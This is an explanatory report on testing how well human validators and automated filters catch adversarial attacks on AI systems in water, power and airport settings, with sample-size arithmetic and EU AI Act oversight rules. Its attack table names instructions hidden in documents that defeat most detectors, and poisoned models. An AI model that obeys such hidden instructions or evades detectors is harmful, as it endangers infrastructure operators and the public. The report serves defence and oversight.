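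In the process industries, a common rule of thumb is that an operator who receives an alarm will fail to prevent the accident one time in ten. Engineers normally use this figure only if the alarm is clear, the operator has a written and practised response, there is enough time to carry it out, and the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment whose failure started the problem. With a filter that flags 95% of attacks, the combined catch rate would be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. But an attacker is most likely to break the last of these conditions. If the alarm relies on the falsified sensor, engineers should assume that the operator won't prevent the accident, however well trained.

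### Person, filter or both, by type of attack

The table combines these results with those for people alone and filters alone. The entries for people apply when they are attentive and have enough time, and the last column gives a general rating of the evidence for each entry.

| Attack | Person | Filter | Both | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on an image | Rarely sees the noise but usually sees that the label is wrong | Good against an attacker who ignores the filter, weak against one who targets it | Probably better than either, though some errors overlap | Moderate for each alone, weak for both (three people, tiny images) |
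| Sticker or patch | Usually sees it | Uncertain unless engineers trained it on similar patches | Probably better than either | Moderate for people, weak for both |
| Edited photograph or scan | Specialists caught 29% to 71% | Noise detectors may miss it | Little gain without outside evidence | Weak (five radiologists) |
| Phishing page altered to pass a detector | Members of the public recognised 62% | The targeted detector misses it | Useful only if something else sends the page for review | Moderate for people, none for both |
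| False sensor readings that contradict one another | May notice, but perhaps too late | A physical-law check can catch large mismatches quickly | Good, because software finds the mismatch and a person finds the cause | Sound in principle, few measurements |
| False sensor readings that agree with one another | Little chance from the display alone | Physical-law checks pass them | Good only with a separate source | Weak (small simulator studies) |
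| Instructions hidden in a document | May notice an odd sentence or an omission | Adaptive attacks defeat most detectors, but isolation can limit what the AI may do | Isolation plus human approval of important actions looks best | Strong for the weakness of detectors, very weak for people and for both |
| Poisoned model | May notice wrong answers but not their cause | Tests on trusted examples can reveal some of the damage | Review of updates with trusted examples looks best | Weak |

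## How can an operator show that the check works, and what do the rules require?

Most evidence on people and filters working together comes from laboratories, so an operator has to measure its own validators' catch rate with test attacks at its own plant. From December 2027, some suppliers and operators in the European Union will have legal duties on human oversight, although the law doesn't require a particular catch rate.

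### A test programme for one plant

The operator should start with the actions that could cause harm, such as closing a large valve, and work back to the inputs that could lead to them. For a substation camera, these inputs might include faint noise, a printed pattern on a coat, and an image with the intruder removed. For a water plant, they might include a false turbidity reading and several readings falsified together. The operator should also set the required catch rate and the deadline for a decision before the first test, because it may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

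Staff then insert the test attacks into normal work. A test item should reach the validator by the usual route but never reach the equipment. At the water plant, the dosing model can keep using the true turbidity while the validator sees a false reading and the dose the model would set for it. If the validator approves the dose, the software discards the approval and tells the validator it was a test. Validators should know that tests happen, but not when.

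A test of the validator's cross-check works only if the outside evidence contradicts the display. For example, a false reading of 4 units is a fair test only when the river is muddy, and testing an attack that edits an intruder out of the picture requires a colleague to stand at the fence. The list of tests also needs protection, because an attacker who could label a real attack as a test might get staff to ignore it. Validators should therefore treat every case as real until they have reached a decision.

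For each test, the operator records whether the validator caught the attack and how long the decision took. A catch after the deadline counts as a miss. The operator must also record false alarms, because a validator who rejects everything would catch every attack. Staff can cross-check a random sample of rejected ordinary inputs to find out which rejections were wrong.

A single overall figure doesn't show where the system fails. Suppose staff insert 60 test attacks before the trigger, with these invented results:

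| Stage | Attacks that arrive | Attacks that pass to the next stage or are stopped | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger flags the input | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| A validator examines it before the deadline | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| The validator rejects it | 42 | 36 | 6 |

The system stopped 36 of 60 attacks (60%), although the validators recognised 36 of the 42 they examined (86%). Perfect validators would raise the share stopped to only 70%, while a perfect trigger would raise it to 75% if the other two stages kept their present success rates. This operator should therefore improve the trigger before giving the validators more training. It should also put some test attacks straight into the review queue, because the attacks that the trigger flags may also be easier for people to recognise.

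The test results no longer apply once the system changes, because a new model, a different threshold, a redesigned screen or a new group of validators can alter the catch rate. The operator can run a concentrated set of tests before such a change goes live, ideally on the non-production equipment that the joint OT guidance recommends, and then return to occasional tests during normal work.

### The model from airport screening

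Airports already test people this way. In *threat image projection* (TIP), software occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb or another threat into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they found it. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 work by Broadbent, which mentions similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Maguire and Dunn evaluated TIP for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a baggage scanner that also detects explosives automatically, an arrangement that resembles a validator behind a technical filter.

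Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write that many airports use TIP to measure how well screeners detect threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, write that airports use it both to monitor detection and to improve it.

Threat image projection (TIP) could plausibly improve detection, because planted threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback, which they almost never get on real threats. Checkpoint screeners tested by Wolfe and colleagues did better when forbidden items were common, which supports the first reason. But a rising TIP score at an airport doesn't prove that TIP caused the rise, because several airports also use training software that adapts its difficulty to each screener, and Schwaninger and Wales link that software to better performance. To separate the effects, an airport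 would have to compare similar screeners with and without TIP on a test new to both groups. The case for using TIP to measure performance is stronger, provided the test items are good.

Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some images used in threat image projection (TIP) look artificial. To study the effect, they gave security officers a simulated screening task with images from an international airport. If officers can recognise a pasted-in bomb by its edges, their score overstates how often they would find a real one. A utility has the same problem if its test pictures carry traces of editing that a skilled attacker would avoid.

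*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* draws on two studies and recommends combining many results before judging any one person, and using a large library of items that represent the threats screeners have to find. A low score may reflect a hard item, an awkward viewing angle, an object lying on top of the threat or a cluttered bag. For a fence camera, the equivalents would be a small figure, a poor angle, a bush in front of the intruder and a busy background. A manager who compares two guards without allowing for these factors may mistake a difference in image difficulty for a difference in skill.

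Tests during normal work show how people perform on the job, but the operator can't control what else is in the picture. A separate computer test gives every validator the same pictures in quiet conditions. If both tests point to the same weakness, the operator has more reason to believe it is real.

### How many test attacks are enough?

Suppose validators catch every one of *n* independent test attacks. If their true catch rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be *pⁿ*. To claim a catch rate above 95% with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough tests that validators with a true rate of only 95% would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all:

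0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

The operator therefore needs 59 tests without a miss. With 58, the chance would still be 5.1%. The table gives the numbers for other claims, including how many tests the operator needs if it allows one miss.

| Catch rate to be shown | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
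| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good team can easily fail the shortest test, which requires catching 59 attacks in a row. Validators with a true catch rate of 98% have only about a 30% chance of passing it. The operator should choose the number of tests and the permitted number of misses in advance. If it starts with 59 tests and adds more after each miss, weak validators get extra chances to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

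At one planted attack a day, 59 tests take about two months. If validators review 20 cases a day, planted attacks make up 5% of what they see, while real attacks at one a month make up less than 0.2%. Because of the rarity effect, the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the tests. This is not a problem as long as the operator keeps planting attacks and validators can't tell them from real ones. If the operator stops after two months, it can't assume that the result still applies.

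The figure also describes the group as a whole, not each validator. If five validators share 59 tests, each sees about 12, and catching all 12 supports a claim of only about 78% for that person.

The arithmetic assumes independent tests, and repeats of one attack are not independent. A guard who has learned to recognise a certain sticker will recognise it again, so 59 copies of it show little about other stickers. Survey statisticians use this approximation for groups of similar observations:

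effective number of tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Here *m* is the number of tests of each attack type, and *r* measures how similar results are within a type, from 0 (no more similar than results for different types) to 1 (always the same). The table assumes 60 tests, no misses and *r* = 0.5.

| Test set | Effective number of tests | Catch rate the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 60 types, once each | 60 | Above 95% |
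| 30 types, twice each | 40 | Above 93% |
| 6 types, 10 times each | 11 | Above 76% |
| 1 type, 60 times | 2 | Above 22% |

The right value of *r* is hard to know. If validators catch every attack, the results don't show whether misses come in clusters, so the operator has to take *r* from earlier trials or guess cautiously. Varying the attacks is usually simpler.

Even a test set with 60 types of attack includes only those that someone at the utility thought of. The result applies to attacks like these, but an adaptive attacker looks for one that the test set doesn't cover. The operator can reduce this gap by asking people who didn't build the defence to study it and design new attacks every few months. The utility should add the successful ones to the test set, but report the catch rate for all the new attacks separately, because that rate better indicates how well the check would work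 against a determined attacker.

### What the PRAETORIAN exercises measured

The EU-funded Horizon 2020 project PRAETORIAN built software to help security managers at linked infrastructures respond to combined cyber and physical attacks. The software collects alerts from many sensors, uses digital twins to connect them, predicts knock-on effects and recommends a response. The evaluation by Piekert and colleagues is useful here mainly for showing how much a well-organised validation can leave unmeasured.

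The 24 participants joined four remote exercises in groups of five to eight. Each exercise lasted a working day. One scenario began with an attack on a hydropower plant that threatened to flood a hospital downstream. Another began with a theft from a laboratory and ended at an airport in a neighbouring country. For most steps of a scenario, the researchers described the events, asked how participants would handle them today, demonstrated the relevant tools and collected opinions. Participants could log in and try the tools, but developers usually demonstrated them on their own screens.

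Participants then rated 31 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers counted an average of 3 or more as a pass, except for statements that criticised the system, which needed an average below 3. The table gives a selection.

| Statement about the system | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It will enhance my awareness of the situation | 4.13 |
| It provides helpful decision support | 4.04 |
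| I would trust its information | 3.96 |
| It will enable faster detection of threats | 3.92 |
| It displays too much information | 3.13 |
| It is user-friendly | 3.00 |
| It is intuitive to use | 2.83 |
| It would fit easily into my current workflow | 2.71 |

By this rule, 26 of the 31 statements passed, though the pass mark was lenient because a neutral answer was enough. The highest-rated statement, at 4.46, was that the system *should* warn users when sensors or important processes are unavailable. Agreement with this statement doesn't show that the system gives such warnings, but the researchers counted it as a pass.

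Participants also completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score was 53.2, ranging from 42.5 to 64.6 across the four exercises. Piekert and colleagues describe this as marginal but not yet unacceptable. They suggest that training could reduce the overload, because participants had received none.

The exercises didn't measure how many attacks participants caught, how many false alarms they raised or how quickly they decided. The 3.92 for faster detection is a forecast by people who had watched a demonstration. No group worked through the same attack without the software, so there is nothing to compare the forecast with. Piekert and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that some participants were the wrong users for certain tools, and that a strike forced some to watch a recording. They recommend realistic simulations in which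 people operate the system themselves. In the scenario with false tide levels at a port, researchers could give half the crews the software, falsify the readings without warning and time how long each crew took to notice.

### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. Article 14 deals with human oversight. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

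- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they are less demanding for a system that proposes a maintenance date than for one that controls traffic lights. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) separately requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

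Article 14 doesn't set a catch rate, a maximum workload or a minimum time for review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet settled when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. It says testing for compliance is likely to be complex. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the law. A warning on the screen might help a provider argue that overseers can remain aware of the bias. But awareness alone is weak protection, because the physicians trained in using AI still scored lower when the model's advice was wrong.

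A dosing system could come with trained staff, a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and still show the validator only the falsified turbidity reading. A regulator could argue that staff can't watch for anomalies without a second source, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

A single required catch rate for all systems would make little sense, because the rate depends on which attacks the test includes. The law could still require operators to measure their own rate and publish the method. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, already expects something similar for response times, measured in simulator runs.

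The article's one precise rule about people covers systems that identify someone remotely by biometric features, such as the face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate. A substation that used cameras to identify people at the fence could come under the rule, but a camera that only distinguishes people from animals would not.

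### Attacks on the model under Article 15

Unlike Article 14, Article 15 mentions attackers. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

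*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can change a model's output unexpectedly. Article 15 of the Act deals with them in separate paragraphs, one on errors and faults and one on attacks. Fog on a lens would fall under the first and a sticker designed to fool the model under the second, and an operator needs tests for both.

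As with oversight, the article sets no minimum number of attacks a system must withstand. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A buyer should ask whether that figure is for clean or attacked inputs, because accuracy can differ widely between the two, as Bunzel's comparison showed.

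### Which infrastructure systems are covered?

Most AI at a utility will probably not count as high-risk. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald (2026) summarises three conditions from the Commission's draft guidelines that must all apply. The system must be a *safety component*. It must help run road traffic, important digital infrastructure such as data centres, or the supply of electricity, gas, heat or water. The organisation using it must also be a critical entity designated by the authorities. The same product can therefore be high-risk at a large water company with that designation but not at a small one without it.

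The guidelines define a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Senses pressure in the drinking water network | No example |
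| Gas | No example | Predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrols a plant with robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Protects the perimeter with cameras or radar | Forecasts demand, or watches network traffic for cyberattacks |

The rules cover the camera at the substation fence if its owner is a critical entity. They probably don't cover the system in the earlier grid dispatch example, where the load forecast was falsified. The Commission excludes even a system that forecasts grid imbalances, whose errors could mislead operators and affect the grid's stability, because it sees no direct link to the harm. The rules also exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity, so the duties may apply to the model that watches the fence but not to a separate detector that protects that model from attack.

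None of the examples covers automatic coagulant dosing. An operator could argue that the model runs the treatment process and doesn't protect the plant's physical integrity. A regulator could reply that a wrong dose can endanger people, which is the Commission's reason for regulating infrastructure AI.

How a human check affects a system's classification is harder to follow. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk. One that detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator" is not, because it only adds to the information on which the operator decides. The distinction may depend on how critical the decision is, but an operator could read it as a reason to add a nominal reviewer and avoid the duty to make human oversight effective. The draft guidance on employment is stricter. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR*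 (2026), a system that influences employment decisions can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice. That article still described the guidance as a draft in November 2026, so the final version could resolve the inconsistency.

Hospitals mostly come under a separate route for regulated products, which include medical devices. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page, this route covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. McCann FitzGerald also lists civil aviation and rail systems as regulated products.

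### When the duties begin

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a hospital's diagnostic device may have eight months longer to comply than a substation camera. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed and won't move again automatically if the standards are late.

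A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030, McCann FitzGerald reports. This deadline matters for water because many utilities are public bodies. A private operator could install a system in November 2027 and run it for years without having to comply.

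The Digital Omnibus also amends the EU's 2018 civil aviation regulation, as its full title in ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* shows, so an airport operator can't rely on the AI Act alone to learn which rules apply to its systems. In the United States, the NRC's review of operator actions at nuclear plants covers timing and reliability in emergencies, not adversarial inputs. The joint OT guidance calls for human involvement in more kinds of infrastructure decisions than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary.

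### Should the law require human review?

The argument for a legal duty is partly that filters are weak against an attacker who studies them. A person can often recognise an intruder in a picture that has fooled the model, and can ask for evidence that no filter receives, such as a water sample or a phone call. A utility may also pay for human review for years without seeing an attack, which makes the review easy to cut. A legal duty makes it harder for an operator to save money by removing the validator, and for a supplier to sell a system without a way to override it.

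In an experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues, people corrected most of a classifier's errors on attacked images. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it objects that the law relies on oversight although "there is no evidence that it actually works". But few of the testers in Anthropic's study rejected a plainly dangerous command, so the objection is strong against a requirement that would accept any approval step without measuring how well it works.

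Such a step can also shift blame from the operator and the supplier to the validator. Suppose an attacker falsifies every reading on a validator's screen, and the validator approves a dose that fits those readings. The log shows a name, a time and a click on "approve". Investigators who rely only on that log will find human error, even though nobody in that position could have caught the attack. The operator and the supplier can then replace or retrain the validator and leave the screen as it was, which makes the water no safer.

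A better rule would specify the conditions for the check as well as requiring a person to be present. The operator would have to give the validator enough time, the authority to stop the action and, where the input could be false, a separate source to check it against. It would also have to run planted tests and keep the results. If well-rested validators repeatedly miss a falsified reading because nothing on the screen contradicts it, the operator knows before any accident that the design is at fault. The same records would protect a validator who later misses a real attack of that kind.

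This would cost small utilities money, and some would do better with a fixed limit on the dose than with another person to approve it. Article 14 allows that choice where the risk is low, because it requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. But a utility that replaces approval with a fixed limit should test the limit with the same planted attacks, because an attacker may be able to cause harm with doses within it.
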